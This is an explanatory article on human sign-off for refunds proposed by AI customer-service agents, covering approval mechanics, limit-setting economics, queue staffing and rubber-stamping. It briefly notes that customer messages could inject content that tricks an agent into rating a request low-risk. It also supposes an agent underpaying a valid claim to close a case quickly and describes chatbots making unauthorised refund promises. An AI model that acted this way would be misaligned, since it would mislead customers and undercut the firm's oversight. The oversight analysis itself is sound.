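# Human sign-off on refunds and concessions proposed by AI agents: delay, approval fatigue and rubber-stamping

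## What human sign-off on an agent's refund is

Human sign-off is a control under which a person, called the approver, must approve a payment before an AI agent can make it. The agent here is a system built on a language model that talks to a firm's customers and can take actions on the firm's accounts, such as looking up an order, changing an address or sending money back. Sign-off can cover any concession, meaning anything of value that the firm gives up to settle a case, including refunds, credits, discounts, waived fees and free replacements. It normally applies only above a set amount, called the approval limit, and smaller refunds go out without human review. Software vendors mostly call this arrangement "human in the loop", a broader term that also covers controls that work quite differently.

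In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gives refunds as an example of what firms can use agents for. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* treats sign-off as temporary, listing large refunds among the actions that need human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". In a report on managing the risks of agents that came out of an international meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that people cannot approve every step an agent takes, so approval should be required only at chosen points. A firm can then relax it as the agent proves reliable.

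### One refund from claim to log

At a hypothetical retailer, an agent proposes 2,000 refunds a day, and 600 of them exceed the approval limit of 50 dollars. In one of the 600, a customer writes in the chat that a 160-dollar coffee grinder arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order and proposes to refund the full price without asking for the grinder back. The proposal is a tool call, a short structured instruction with an order number and an amount. Another program would normally carry it out at once.

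Before that happens, the software checks the call against a rule. The rule can be as simple as the one-line test in Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* (ADK is the company's kit for building agents), which checks whether a reimbursement exceeds 1,000 dollars. The payments company Stripe, in *Set up two-party approvals*, lets a firm combine the amount with who is asking and how many requests have come in recently. Stripe requires approval by default for refunds that an agent initiates. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that fixed logic should make this decision, because a language model that has read the customer's messages might be tricked by something the customer planted there into rating a request as low-risk.

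The grinder refund is over the limit, so it pauses. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the mechanism. Instead of running the refund, the software records an interruption and gives the firm's application a list of pending items and a saved copy of the agent's state. The application approves or rejects each item, and the same run resumes from where it stopped. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that a firm can store the saved state in a database, so the approver can take hours without a server sitting idle. The payment provider can also impose the pause. When an agent asks Stripe for a refund that a rule covers, Stripe returns an error and automatically opens an approval request. This should work even if the agent's developer forgot to add a check.

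The approver then gets a file, whose contents vary a lot between designs. Fin, a customer-service agent from the software firm Intercom, passes along the question, the fields to fill in and recent messages from the conversation, according to Fin's help pages. Stripe attaches a justification from the requester, which is six words long in its sample for developers. In Agno's *Human approval*, documentation for another agent toolkit, a worked example with a 500-dollar refund displays the tool's name and arguments, and then confirms. The example is a few lines of sample code, and a firm would presumably build more around it. AWS lists showing a reviewer only the proposed action, without the reasoning or data behind it, as a common mistake, because it makes the review a formality. For the grinder, the approver might see only "refund, 160 dollars", or a page that shows three earlier reports of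 broken goods from the same customer since spring.

The approver can approve, amend the amount, refuse, or ask for more information, such as a photograph of the crack. *Human-in-the-loop*, from LangChain, which makes another agent toolkit, lists almost the same options: approve, edit, reject and "respond". To ask for a photograph, the approver has to reject the refund with a comment, after which the agent can return to the customer and propose again. Text entered under "respond" goes back to the agent as the result of a successful call, so typing "get a photo first" there would leave the agent with a record of a completed refund. LangChain also warns that large edits can lead the model to run the tool more than once, which could mean paying a refund twice. Google's sample for leave requests guards against a different error, granting more than was requested. The manager enters the number of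 days granted, and the code takes the smaller of that number and the number requested.

None of this software guarantees that a person decides. Fin accepts an answer from the firm's own automated logic and, according to Fin's *Procedures* (2026), has also been able to ask another AI agent since May 2026. OpenAI's toolkit has an option to approve a tool for the rest of a run, so that later uses of the tool don't pause for approval. AWS accepts standing permissions for narrow, routine operations but advises against blanket ones, because they remove human review from a whole class of actions.

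Fin sends the customer nothing during the pause unless the firm has written a waiting message. The firm also sets how long the pause can last, with a minimum of one minute and no maximum. When the time runs out, Fin sends a timeout message, ends the procedure and escalates the conversation. Stripe's requests expire after 14 days. Neither system pays if no one responds, and AWS likewise recommends blocking the action as the usual fallback.

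If the approver agrees, the refund runs. Stripe does this automatically, although an approved refund can still fail, and it issues separate notices for approval, success and failure. According to LangChain's documentation, its software applies the rule again when the agent resumes, and if the rule no longer covers the call, the tool runs even if the approver refused. Suppose the retailer raises its limit from 50 to 200 dollars at noon while the grinder request is waiting. The refund could then go out even if an approver refuses it at five past twelve.

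The last part of sign-off is the log, which AWS says should record the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. The two times show how long the request waited for a response, but not how long the reviewer spent reading it. Stripe records approvals and denials in its security history. Fin does not report individual decisions that reach it through a firm's own system, so the firm has to record them itself.

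### Controls that resemble sign-off

A fixed cap is easy to confuse with an approval limit because both are numbers. Stripe offers both controls in one menu, where "require approval" pauses the refund until someone decides and "block" rejects it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, apply rules that always deny first, then rules that always allow, and leave the remaining cases to a person. The retailer could let its agent pay refunds of up to 50 dollars alone, send larger ones up to 1,000 dollars to an approver, and block anything above that. A cap adds no cost per request and avoids lapses in human attention, but it also blocks a legitimate refund for a broken 1,200-dollar sofa.

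Sign-off also differs from a handover, in which a member of staff takes over the chat and the agent leaves it. Intercom's *Human in the loop approvals for Fin Procedures* describes sign-off as a teammate filling in a decision while Fin keeps control of the conversation. The approver need not work in customer service; Intercom's example is a finance manager who approves a refund from Slack, the workplace chat program. OpenAI's practical guide calls for a handover when the agent repeatedly fails to understand the customer, and for human oversight when a refund is large. With sign-off, the firm gives up the chance to question the customer directly, so the approver mostly has to work from the file.

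The customer's own confirmation ("Shall I refund 160 dollars to your card?") guards against an agent that has misunderstood the customer. It doesn't protect the firm from undeserved refunds, because a customer who wants one will say yes. AWS recommends one mechanism when the end user confirms and another when reviewers have a role of their own. The two kinds of approval are easy to confuse in practice. In one version of Google's reimbursement sample, the user sees a message that amounts over 1,000 dollars need a manager's approval, but the same user also sees a "Confirm" button. Once someone presses it, the sample reports the sum as "approved by manager". This is demonstration code, but a developer who copied it unchanged would have a customer confirmation labelled as a manager's sign-off. Stripe prevents this in its own approvals by not letting anyone approve their own request.

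An audit happens after the money has been paid. *I'm a consumer rights expert*, from the consumer group Which?, reports that the CMA suggested an audit in which someone with suitable experience regularly reviews an agent's exchanges with customers about returns. An audit doesn't keep customers waiting and can be used to correct the agent's later behaviour, but it cannot stop the payment under review.

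### When the agent has already promised the money

Suppose the agent told the grinder's owner that 160 dollars were on their way before the request reached an approver. The approver then decides that the claim should be refused, but sees in the transcript that the customer has already been promised the money. The pause stopped the payment but not the promise, because these toolkits pause only tool calls, and an ordinary chat message is not a tool call.

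An agent's promise to a customer may bind the firm. The Civil Resolution Tribunal considered such a promise in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). When Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death, Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The chatbot linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt was awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

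The ruling is limited because it comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and concerns a chatbot that misdescribed a policy, which is not quite the same as granting a particular refund. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Moffatt had bought last-minute tickets at full fare. The owner of the grinder may have lost nothing because of the chat, unless it led them to throw the grinder away or buy another. The tribunal also left open whether contract terms could have protected Air Canada, because the airline never produced them.

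Even so, the approver can no longer assume that refusing does no harm. A request is bad if the firm would refuse it knowing all the facts, and the promise is now one of those facts, so a claim that deserved refusal before the agent made the promise may deserve payment afterwards. It is probably sensible to approve such a claim, give the promise as the reason in the log, and report the fault in the agent separately.

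Careful wording can keep an agent from promising a refund before it is approved. Google's sample instructs the agent to say, in the same message as the tool call, that a large reimbursement needs a manager's approval. A language model will not follow such an instruction every time, so a fixed waiting message, which Fin allows, is safer, provided the agent has not promised the refund earlier in the chat.

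### Catch rate, wrong refusals and prevalence

Platform documentation shows how vendors build the control but gives no evidence on how well approvers do the job. Judging that takes a few measures, including prevalence, which is the share of requests in the queue that are bad. The retailer's 600 requests arrive over a 10-hour day and average 150 dollars. Each review takes 4 minutes and costs 2 dollars. Suppose 2% of the requests are bad, for example because the grinder works perfectly or the card company has already given the customer the money back. Approvers then see 12 bad requests a day that look the same as the 588 legitimate ones.

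The catch rate is the share of those 12 that the approver stops. A wrong refusal is a legitimate request that the approver turns down. Here are two imaginary approvers on the same day's queue:

| | Reads the files | Approves everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad requests stopped (of 12) | 9 | 0 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 0% |
| Wrong refusals (of 588) | 6 | 0 |
| Correct decisions (of 600) | 591, or 98.5% | 588, or 98% |

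The accuracy figures in the bottom row are misleading because bad requests are rare. Someone who approves every request without opening a file is right 98% of the time, only half a percentage point less than a careful approver who stops three quarters of the bad requests. Low prevalence also makes refusals less reliable than they look. Of the 15 requests the careful approver refuses, 6 (40%) come from customers with a good claim.

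The retailer also cannot calculate the catch rate from its log. The log records 15 refusals, but the 3 bad requests that got through look like any other approval until someone examines them again. These figures cover only the queue. The 1,400 daily refunds below the limit never reach an approver, so the limit determines how many bad refunds sign-off could catch.

AWS lists two opposite failures among its common mistakes. The first is that sign-off can be too slow. With no time limit and no substitute for an absent reviewer, the refund stalls, and the customer with the cracked grinder writes again or goes to the card company. The second is that sign-off can fail to stop bad refunds. Reviewers who get every action regardless of risk tire and start to approve by reflex. The retailer then spends 1,200 dollars a day on reviews and still pays all 12 bad requests, worth about 1,800 dollars at the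 average size. A firm that presses its approvers to clear a slow queue can easily cause the second failure, because they can get through 600 files fastest by approving them unread.

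## Setting the amount above which a person must approve

With a 50-dollar limit, the retailer's approvers review 600 refunds a day, which costs 1,200 dollars. To judge whether that limit is sensible, the retailer needs to know the refund size below which a review costs more than it saves.

### When a review pays for itself

A request is bad with probability p, and the approver stops a bad request with probability d, the catch rate. Stopping a bad request saves the firm L, the part of the concession it could not have recovered after paying. A review therefore saves p × d × L on average.

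Against this stands c, the cost of the approver's time and of the customer's wait. The request is also legitimate with probability 1 − p. The approver turns down a legitimate request with probability f, and each wrong refusal costs the firm K in complaints, repeat contacts and lost business. (K does not count the withheld refund as a gain, because the firm owed it.) The review pays when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × K

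and dividing by p × d gives the break-even loss:

L = (c + (1 − p) × f × K) / (p × d)

If the firm can recover none of the money, L equals the amount of the refund, so the firm should set the limit at the break-even loss.

At the retailer, p is 2% and c is 2 dollars. If approvers catch 70% of bad requests and never refuse a good one, the break-even amount is 2 / 0.014, or about 143 dollars. If they also refuse 1% of good requests, at a cost of 40 dollars each, the average cost of a review rises by 39 cents and the break-even amount rises to about 171 dollars.

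A limit of 50 dollars is therefore too low, because reviewing a 50-dollar refund costs 2 dollars and saves only 70 cents on average. The retailer could easily miss this, because the average request in its queue is 150 dollars, and a review at that size saves 2.10 dollars. Leaving wrong refusals aside, reviewing the whole queue gains 60 dollars a day. But if 400 of the 600 requests are below 143 dollars and average 80, while the other 200 average 290, reviewing the smaller ones loses 352 dollars a day and reviewing the larger ones gains 412. Someone who looked only at the total would see that review roughly breaks even, and would probably leave the limit alone.

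Treating K as fixed is a simplification. It probably grows with the amount, because a customer wrongly denied 1,500 dollars is more likely to go to the card company than one denied 60. This can matter a lot when approvers miss many bad refunds. With a catch rate of 35%, a wrong-refusal rate of 2% and K at 40% of the refund, a review saves 0.70% of the amount but loses 0.78% through wrong refusals, even before counting the approver's time, so no refund is large enough to be worth reviewing.

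The formula also leaves out deterrence. Some people may never try a false 500-dollar claim because they expect a person to review it. Without their claims, p is lower, which makes the control look less useful than it is.

### The limit depends on the approvers

If the catch rate is 35% instead of 70%, the break-even amount doubles from 143 dollars to about 286. It would then be better to raise the limit or improve the approvers' work than to lower the limit and have them review more requests. On these numbers, lowering the limit loses money because each extra review saves half as much, and a longer queue may reduce the catch rate further. Getting the catch rate back to 70% on the 200 larger requests would save another 406 dollars a day, a rough guide to what better files or more time per request could be worth.

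The retailer can only partly work out these numbers from the log. Suppose someone re-examines the refusals and finds that 8 or 9 a day were right. Out of 600 requests, p × d is then about 1.4%, which is all the formula needs from p and d to show whether reviews are currently worth their cost. But 8 or 9 correct refusals could be 70% of 12 bad requests or 35% of 24. If there are 12, the retailer loses about 540 dollars a day on the bad requests that get through. If there are 24, it loses about 2,340 dollars a day and should help its approvers catch more bad requests before it changes the limit.

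The retailer therefore can't set a sensible limit without measuring how well its approvers judge refunds, for instance by re-examining a sample of those they approved. It also needs to examine a sample of refunds below the limit, which nobody has checked and for which p could be quite different.

### Amount as a stand-in for risk

A dollar limit treats every 100-dollar refund alike. That is reasonable only if bad requests are about equally common among all kinds of refund and the firm loses the same share of the money each time. The table applies the formula to invented cases, assuming that reviewers catch 70% of bad requests and never refuse a valid one, and that each review costs 2 dollars.

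| Request | Chance it is bad | Share of the amount lost | Break-even amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average refund in the queue | 2% | 100% | 143 dollars |
| "Never arrived" claim for earphones that resell easily | 10% | 100% | 29 dollars |
| Fourth claim in a month from one customer | 8% | 100% | 36 dollars |
| Return that the warehouse has already scanned in | 0.2% | 100% | 1,429 dollars |
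| Store credit that costs the firm half its face value | 2% | 50% | 286 dollars |

Under the 50-dollar limit, a 45-dollar claim for missing earphones is paid without review, although a review would save 3.15 dollars on average. A 900-dollar refund for goods already back in the warehouse goes to an approver, although that review saves only 1.26 dollars on average. Store credit costs the firm less than its face value because the firm pays only its own cost for the goods and some customers never spend the credit. The difference is smaller if the customer would have bought the goods anyway, since the credit then replaces a sale at full price.

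People in the payments business seem to agree that a payment's size is only one factor in deciding whether a person should review it. PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, a trade-press summary of interviews, lists payment size, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information as factors that together help determine when a person steps in. It gives no dollar limits.

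*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a more formal rule. An agent should escalate if its probability of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds an autonomous spending limit. Any one of these is enough, so the decision doesn't depend on the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost. With thresholds of 90% and 150 dollars, a 12-dollar refund with a 20% chance of being bad goes to an approver, which saves only 1.68 dollars on average, while a 140-dollar refund with a 5% chance of being bad goes through without a review that would save 4.90 dollars.

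The rule works this way only if refunds count as reversible. The guide lists purchases as irreversible, and money sent to a customer's card is about as hard to get back. If the retailer classes refunds as irreversible, every refund needs approval and the spending limit has no effect. The rule is easier to defend for an agent that might also delete files or send emails, where nobody can sensibly estimate L in money. For refunds, L is usually known, so multiplying is better.

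### One limit or several

A firm could set different limits for different customers and reasons for claiming. A customer with ten years of orders and hardly any claims might have a p of 0.5%, and might cost the firm 200 dollars if a wrong refusal drove them away. With f at 1%, the break-even amount for that customer is about 1,140 dollars. New customers with honest claims would wait more often, which would harm them and perhaps the firm.

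Refund limits that vary by reason are weak if the agent relies on the customer for the reason. *How AI Agents Handle Refunds and Returns*, from the vendor Simba Voice, suggests letting an agent refund up to 50 dollars for returns within the standard window and up to 100 dollars for shipping problems that are clearly the company's fault. Its sample puts both limits in the agent's instructions and in the refund function, so the function enforces them even if the agent ignores its instructions. But the function takes the reason as an input, which the agent presumably fills in from what the customer said, so a customer could double the limit by blaming the courier. The retailer would have to check the reason against something the customer doesn't control, such as the courier's tracking record.

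Several limits are also harder to estimate than one. Suppose a category has 100 refunds a month and 2% of them are bad. Even if the retailer investigates every refund, it will find no bad ones in roughly one month out of eight, and five or more in about one month out of twenty. From one month's data, it could therefore conclude that the category needs no limit, or that the limit should be 57 dollars or less. I expect most firms to do better with two or three broad classes than with twenty narrow ones.

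A cumulative limit deals with the customer who claims 45 dollars six times in a month. No single refund exceeds 50 dollars, but together they come to 270. With a cumulative limit of 143 dollars, the fourth claim would go to an approver. That claim is for only 45 dollars, but reviewing it is still worthwhile because a fourth claim is more likely to be bad, and refusing it may also prevent the fifth and sixth.

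Existing software only partly supports this. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that can count an agent's earlier actions or keep a running total under a threshold. The rules cover only the current session, and a condition can look back at most 24 hours. The caller supplies the session identifier, and each new session starts from zero, so if each chat is its own session, the customer with six claims in six chats never reaches the limit. Stripe's listed conditions for approval rules don't include the customer's history or the reason for the refund, and Stripe allows only one active rule per action. A retailer that wants a monthly total per customer probably has to keep it in its own database and check it before issuing the refund.

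### Clustering just below the limit

So far we have treated p as fixed, but people who know the limit can keep their requests under it. Economists have measured this in public purchasing, where contracts above a set value need a slower and stricter procedure.

Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, used records of US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. Below the limit, officials could buy using informal quotations. Above it, they generally had to write an evaluation plan, score the offers and negotiate under close oversight. Contracts clustered just below the limit of 100,000 dollars and dropped off sharply above it. When the government raised the limit to 150,000 dollars at the start of fiscal year 2011, the cluster moved to 150,000, after a transition year with spikes at both amounts. This move is stronger evidence that the limit affected contract size than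 the original cluster alone, because officials like round numbers and there are spikes at many of them.

Carril used the trend in contracts well away from both limits to estimate how contracts would have been distributed if the limit had stayed at 100,000 dollars. By this estimate, raising the limit led to about 4,095 additional contracts a year and more than 500 million dollars in extra annual spending. The old limit had therefore stopped officials from making some purchases, as well as shrinking some contracts.

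Carril doubts that officials splitting large contracts into small ones explains much of the pile of contracts just below the threshold. The pile looked almost the same among offices that bought from a given firm only once in the year. The number of contracts also rose after the threshold increased, whereas it should have fallen if officials no longer needed to split them.

Carril also found that contracts newly exempt from the strict procedure had smaller cost overruns and shorter delays. In a model fitted to the data, the strict procedure cost an average of $12,800 per contract, and officials who shared the government's aims handled over 82% of purchases. The best limit in the model was $345,000. As in the refund formula, an expensive check on mostly sound requests calls for a high limit, though the exact figure depends on a simplified model.

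The Czech evidence is less reassuring about what happens below a limit. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) studied a reform of July 2006 that let officials invite five or more firms of their choice, instead of holding an open competition, if a contract's expected value was below a new limit. The version in Palguta's dissertation, *Economic Impact of Voting and Procurement Rules* (2016), covers more than 45,000 procurements from 2005 to 2010. Because the limits were new, the study could compare the same range of values before and after the reform. The number of contracts in a narrow band just below the limit rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. Palguta estimates that officials had manipulated the value of about 11% of the contracts awarded under the simplified procedure.

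Officials set the expected value themselves, and the clustering was stronger in construction and services, where outsiders find it harder to judge what a job should cost. After the reform, construction contracts just below the limit were three times as likely to go to firms whose owners could stay anonymous. This suggests that the requests people deliberately keep under a limit can be worse than average, though it doesn't prove corruption in any given contract.

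Both studies concern officials spending public money, so the percentages don't carry over to refunds, though the behaviour plausibly does. A customer who reads online that the retailer refunds up to 50 dollars without questions can claim 49, or report two broken items in separate chats. An agent with access to the limit might offer 50 dollars on a 70-dollar claim because that closes the case at once, leaving a customer with a valid claim 20 dollars short. Other customers may abandon a legitimate 160-dollar claim when they hear that it needs approval, much as officials gave up purchases above the federal limit. The retailer would record a saving, although the customer is affected much as if the claim had been wrongly refused.

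The retailer can check its own records for refunds clustered just below the limit, but a cluster at 49.99 dollars proves little, because shops price many goods at 49.99. A better test is to move the limit and see whether the cluster moves too. Enforcing the limit in code and leaving it out of the agent's instructions also helps, because the agent then can't reveal the number or aim for it. Sending approvers a few randomly chosen refunds from below the limit would make it riskier to claim 49 dollars to avoid review.

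### Limits that vendors and developers have published

Most of the refund limits published for AI agents in 2025 and 2026 come from vendors' examples. In December 2025, TechCrunch's *AWS announces new capabilities for its AI agent builder* quoted an example from David Richardson, the vice president in charge of AWS's agent platform, in which an agent refunds up to 100 dollars automatically and brings in a person for anything larger. Amazon's announcement of the same product used a rule that blocks all refunds above 1,000 dollars, a cap that involves no approver. Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* (2025), a developer blog post, gives a sample rule that permits refunds under 200 dollars for users with a refund role.

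A developer building an agent for Shopify stores described a similar amount in a forum post, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*. The agent would refund up to about $200 or the value of the order without approval, and would pause and escalate after a streak of errors. The developer was still planning this and asked what had worked for others in production.

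None of these sources justifies its number with data on losses or on how well approvers perform. The formula can instead be solved for the share of bad requests that would make each amount right. Assuming a review costs 2 dollars and catches 70% of bad requests, Simba Voice's 50-dollar limit is right if 5.7% of requests are bad, the 100-dollar example if 2.9% are, and a 200-dollar limit if 1.4% are. Such round amounts seem to come more from habit than from calculation, although shops do differ.

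Stripe's default, which requires approval for every refund an agent initiates, is stricter than all of them. As a permanent limit it can't pay for itself, because even if every request were bad, a 2-dollar review that catches 70% of them would lose money on refunds below 2.86 dollars. It is easier to justify for the first few weeks, when the retailer doesn't yet know p and d and can use the reviews to make first estimates.

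## Waiting time and staffing in the approval queue

With a limit of 50 dollars, the retailer's approvers receive 60 requests an hour. How long each customer waits for an answer depends on how many approvers are on duty and how long they spend on each request.

### Why waits climb before approvers run out of time

The arrival rate is the number of requests that reach the queue in an hour, here 60. The service time is the length of one review, here 4 minutes. That is 240 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 4 people constantly busy. With 5 approvers on duty, utilisation (the share of their time spent on reviews) is 80%.

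Queues form because requests come in clumps, and approvers can clear a backlog only in their spare time. If requests came exactly a minute apart and every review took exactly 4 minutes, nobody would wait, even with 4 approvers. At 80% utilisation, five approvers have 60 spare minutes an hour between them. At 96% they have 12, so the same backlog takes five times as long to clear.

The standard formula for such a queue is Erlang C, which call centres use to plan staffing. Let a be the workload, measured in approvers (here 4), c the number of approvers and s the service time. The chance that a new request has to wait is

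C = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B), where B = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a)

and the mean wait before a review starts is

W = C × s / (c − a)

C is the share of the time when every approver is busy. B represents those times, and the other terms represent the times when at least one approver is free. The mean wait is C times the service time, divided by the number of spare approvers. At the retailer, B is 42.7 and the other terms add up to 34.3, so C is 55%. With one spare approver, the mean wait is 0.55 × 4 / 1, or about 2.2 minutes.

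With 20% more requests, the workload rises to 4.8, leaving only 0.2 of an approver spare. The mean wait rises to 18 minutes, mostly because the formula divides by this spare capacity, which was previously 1.

| Requests an hour | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 60% | 24% | 0.5 minutes |
| 60 | 80% | 55% | 2.2 minutes |
| 66 | 88% | 72% | 4.8 minutes |
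| 72 | 96% | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 74 | 99% | 97% | 58 minutes |

At 75 requests an hour there is no stable average wait, and the queue tends to keep growing. The same happens on an ordinary day if one of the five approvers is off sick. Some customers also wait much longer than the average. At 60 requests an hour, fewer than 5% of customers wait more than 10 minutes. At 72, more than half do, and almost 5% wait over an hour.

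The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), and that equally fast approvers share one queue. It also assumes that every request stays in the queue until it is answered. This fits approvals better than phone calls, because a refund request stays in the queue even if the customer closes the chat, whereas a caller who hangs up drops out. Requests don't arrive independently when a single event causes many of them, such as a courier losing a van full of parcels and fifty customers writing in at once.

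Sharing one queue makes the mean wait much shorter. If the software instead assigns each request to a named approver on arrival, each of the five has a separate queue that receives 12 requests an hour. Utilisation is still 80%, but the mean wait rises to 16 minutes, because one approver can be idle while another has four requests waiting.

Erlang C also gives the average wait once the queue has reached a steady state, which at 96% utilisation takes longer than a 10-hour day. If the approvers start each morning with an empty queue, the average wait is probably closer to 10 minutes than 18.

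### How hurried reviews shorten the queue

The formula assumes that the service time stays the same however long the queue gets. *Telephone Call Centers*, a research review by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, calls the traditional models valuable but fundamentally limited in a setting where the behaviour of customers and employees is so closely tied to performance. At 72 requests an hour, the retailer's approvers would see about 22 requests waiting on average and might well speed up.

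If each review takes 3 minutes instead of 4, the mean wait falls to 0.9 minutes. The table compares shorter reviews with other responses to the same surge. The last row assumes, as before, that two thirds of the requests are for less than the break-even amount of 143 dollars.

| Response to 72 requests an hour | Time per review | Utilisation | Mean wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 4 minutes | 96% | 18 minutes |
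| Add a sixth approver | 4 minutes | 80% | 1.7 minutes |
| Hurry | 3 minutes | 72% | 0.9 minutes |
| Raise the limit to 143 dollars and keep three approvers | 4 minutes | 53% | 0.8 minutes |

When reviewers hurry, they spend a quarter less time on each customer's file, but waiting time and utilisation don't measure this loss. Both figures are lower than on an ordinary day, even though the queue handles 20% more requests. A manager who tracks only these two figures would conclude that hurrying reviewers works better than hiring more of them.

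Adding a sixth approver costs less than letting reviewers hurry if hurrying lowers the catch rate by more than 14 percentage points, say from 70% to 55%. At 2 dollars per 4-minute review, the extra approver costs 300 dollars a day, while the 720 requests include about 14 bad ones, worth 2,160 dollars in total. Raising the limit may be better still, since reviews of the smaller refunds already cost more than they saved.

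### Patent examiners with less time grant more patents

The best evidence on hurried approval comes from the US Patent Office, which gives examiners less time per application as it promotes them. For artificial intelligence applications, an examiner gets 45.1 hours each at pay grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used records of 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012. They compared the same examiners before and after promotion, so the result doesn't simply reflect the office promoting examiners who were already lenient. Supervisors also assign applications within a technical group largely at random, so senior examiners shouldn't be getting much stronger ones.

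Patent examiners' grant rate rose by 19 percentage points as they moved from GS-7 to GS-14, compared with an overall rate of 68%. Controlling for years of experience reduced the rise to about 11 points, and the full range of estimates was 9 to 19. The rate jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down while examiners stayed at the same grade, a pattern that growing lax with age does not easily explain. Examiners with less time also made less use of rejections for obviousness, which take the most searching. The patents they granted at GS-14 were 21 percentage points less likely to be renewed after four years, which suggests that the additional patents were weaker than average.

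Promotion also loosens supervision, because examiners gain partial authority within GS-13 to sign off their own work, and full authority at GS-14. Frakes and Wasserman point out that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision. But in the estimate that allows for experience, slightly more than half of the 11 points come at the two promotions that formally loosen supervision, so the effect of time alone could be nearer 5 points.

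The size of the effect doesn't carry over to refunds. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, compared with 4 minutes for a refund, and they work under the same time allowance for years, while a busy queue may last an afternoon. Examiners also have to grant an application unless they can give reasons for rejecting it, because the law presumes it is valid. Refund approvers have no such rule unless the firm creates one.

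The effect would also be harder to see at the retailer. The careful approver described earlier turned down 15 of 600 requests, so if that approver stopped checking requests, the approval rate would rise by only 2.5 points, from 97.5% to 100%, and a manager could easily attribute the rise to a week of better requests.

### What happens to a request that nobody answers

A firm has to decide whether the software should approve a refund request that reaches its time limit, refuse it, or hold it until someone is free. If requests jump to 90 an hour for a day and five approvers can review only 75 an hour, about 150 requests go unanswered over the day, of which 3 are bad.

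If the software approves all 150 requests, the retailer pays the 3 bad ones and loses 450 dollars. If it refuses them, it turns away 147 customers with good claims, which costs 5,880 dollars at 40 dollars per wrong refusal. If it holds them, the team needs two extra hours to clear the backlog. Those reviews cost 300 dollars, and the team will miss about one bad request, so holding costs roughly as much as approving, before counting the harm to customers who wait overnight.

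Refusal by default is therefore a poor choice for ordinary refunds. It also means telling customers that their claim failed when nobody has looked at it, and it does not remove any legal right they have to a refund.

Approval by default looks cheap only until customers learn about it. Then someone with a false claim can file when the queue is longest, or lengthen it by filing many claims at once. The rule also gives approvers less reason to review requests, since ignoring a request has the same result as approving it. It also keeps recorded waits low. At 72 requests an hour, a 30-minute limit would release only about 1% of requests unread, because each released request shortens the wait for the rest. In a larger surge that share would rise quickly, but no recorded wait would exceed 30 minutes.

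A mixed rule seems better. The software could pay small requests from customers with clean records, up to a fixed daily total, and hold the rest while alerting a second approver. The retailer should count these automatic payments separately from requests a person approved, or its approval log will include reviews that never took place.

### Legal deadlines for paying refunds

Some refunds have a legal deadline. Article 13 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives a trader 14 days to repay a consumer who withdraws from an online purchase. The period starts on the day the consumer informs the trader, which could be the day of the chat with the agent, even if an approver doesn't see the request until later. The trader may generally withhold the refund until it receives the goods or proof that the consumer has sent them. Stripe's approval requests expire after 14 days, so an unanswered one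 could stay open past the legal deadline.

Faulty goods can have a different refund deadline. Under section 20 of Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, the trader must pay without undue delay, and at most 14 days after agreeing that the customer is entitled to a refund. For the cracked grinder, the wait for approval would probably come before the 14 days start. But if the agent has already told the customer that a refund is due, the customer could argue that the firm agreed then and that the 14 days started at that point.

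The US Department of Transportation's 2024 refund rule gives airlines seven business days to refund tickets bought by credit card and 20 calendar days for other payments. It applies, for example, when a flight is cancelled and the passenger turns down the alternatives, and the airline must often pay without waiting for a claim. An approver of these refunds has little to decide beyond whether the passenger qualifies. Ordinary retail returns in the US have no general federal deadline.

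These periods are far longer than the waits in a staffed queue, so they matter mainly for requests that a firm holds by default or that wait for one manager who is on holiday. A firm that holds requests needs a second timer that starts when the customer first writes.

### Claims filed by customers' own AI agents

Customers can now use their own AI agents to claim refunds. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes a woman in San Francisco who got $250 back on returns she would not have pursued before. Meta's Muse agent offers to file refund claims, while Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase ban such agents from carrying out transactions for customers.

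As of October 2026, there seems to be no public count of how many refund claims these agents file. ConsumerAffairs reports a survey of 1,000 US consumers in which 35% had used an AI agent for a customer-service request at least once, and 58% said they would be more likely to push back after a refusal if they were using AI. The survey comes from Capacity, which sells customer-service automation, and the 58% figure reflects what people expect to do.

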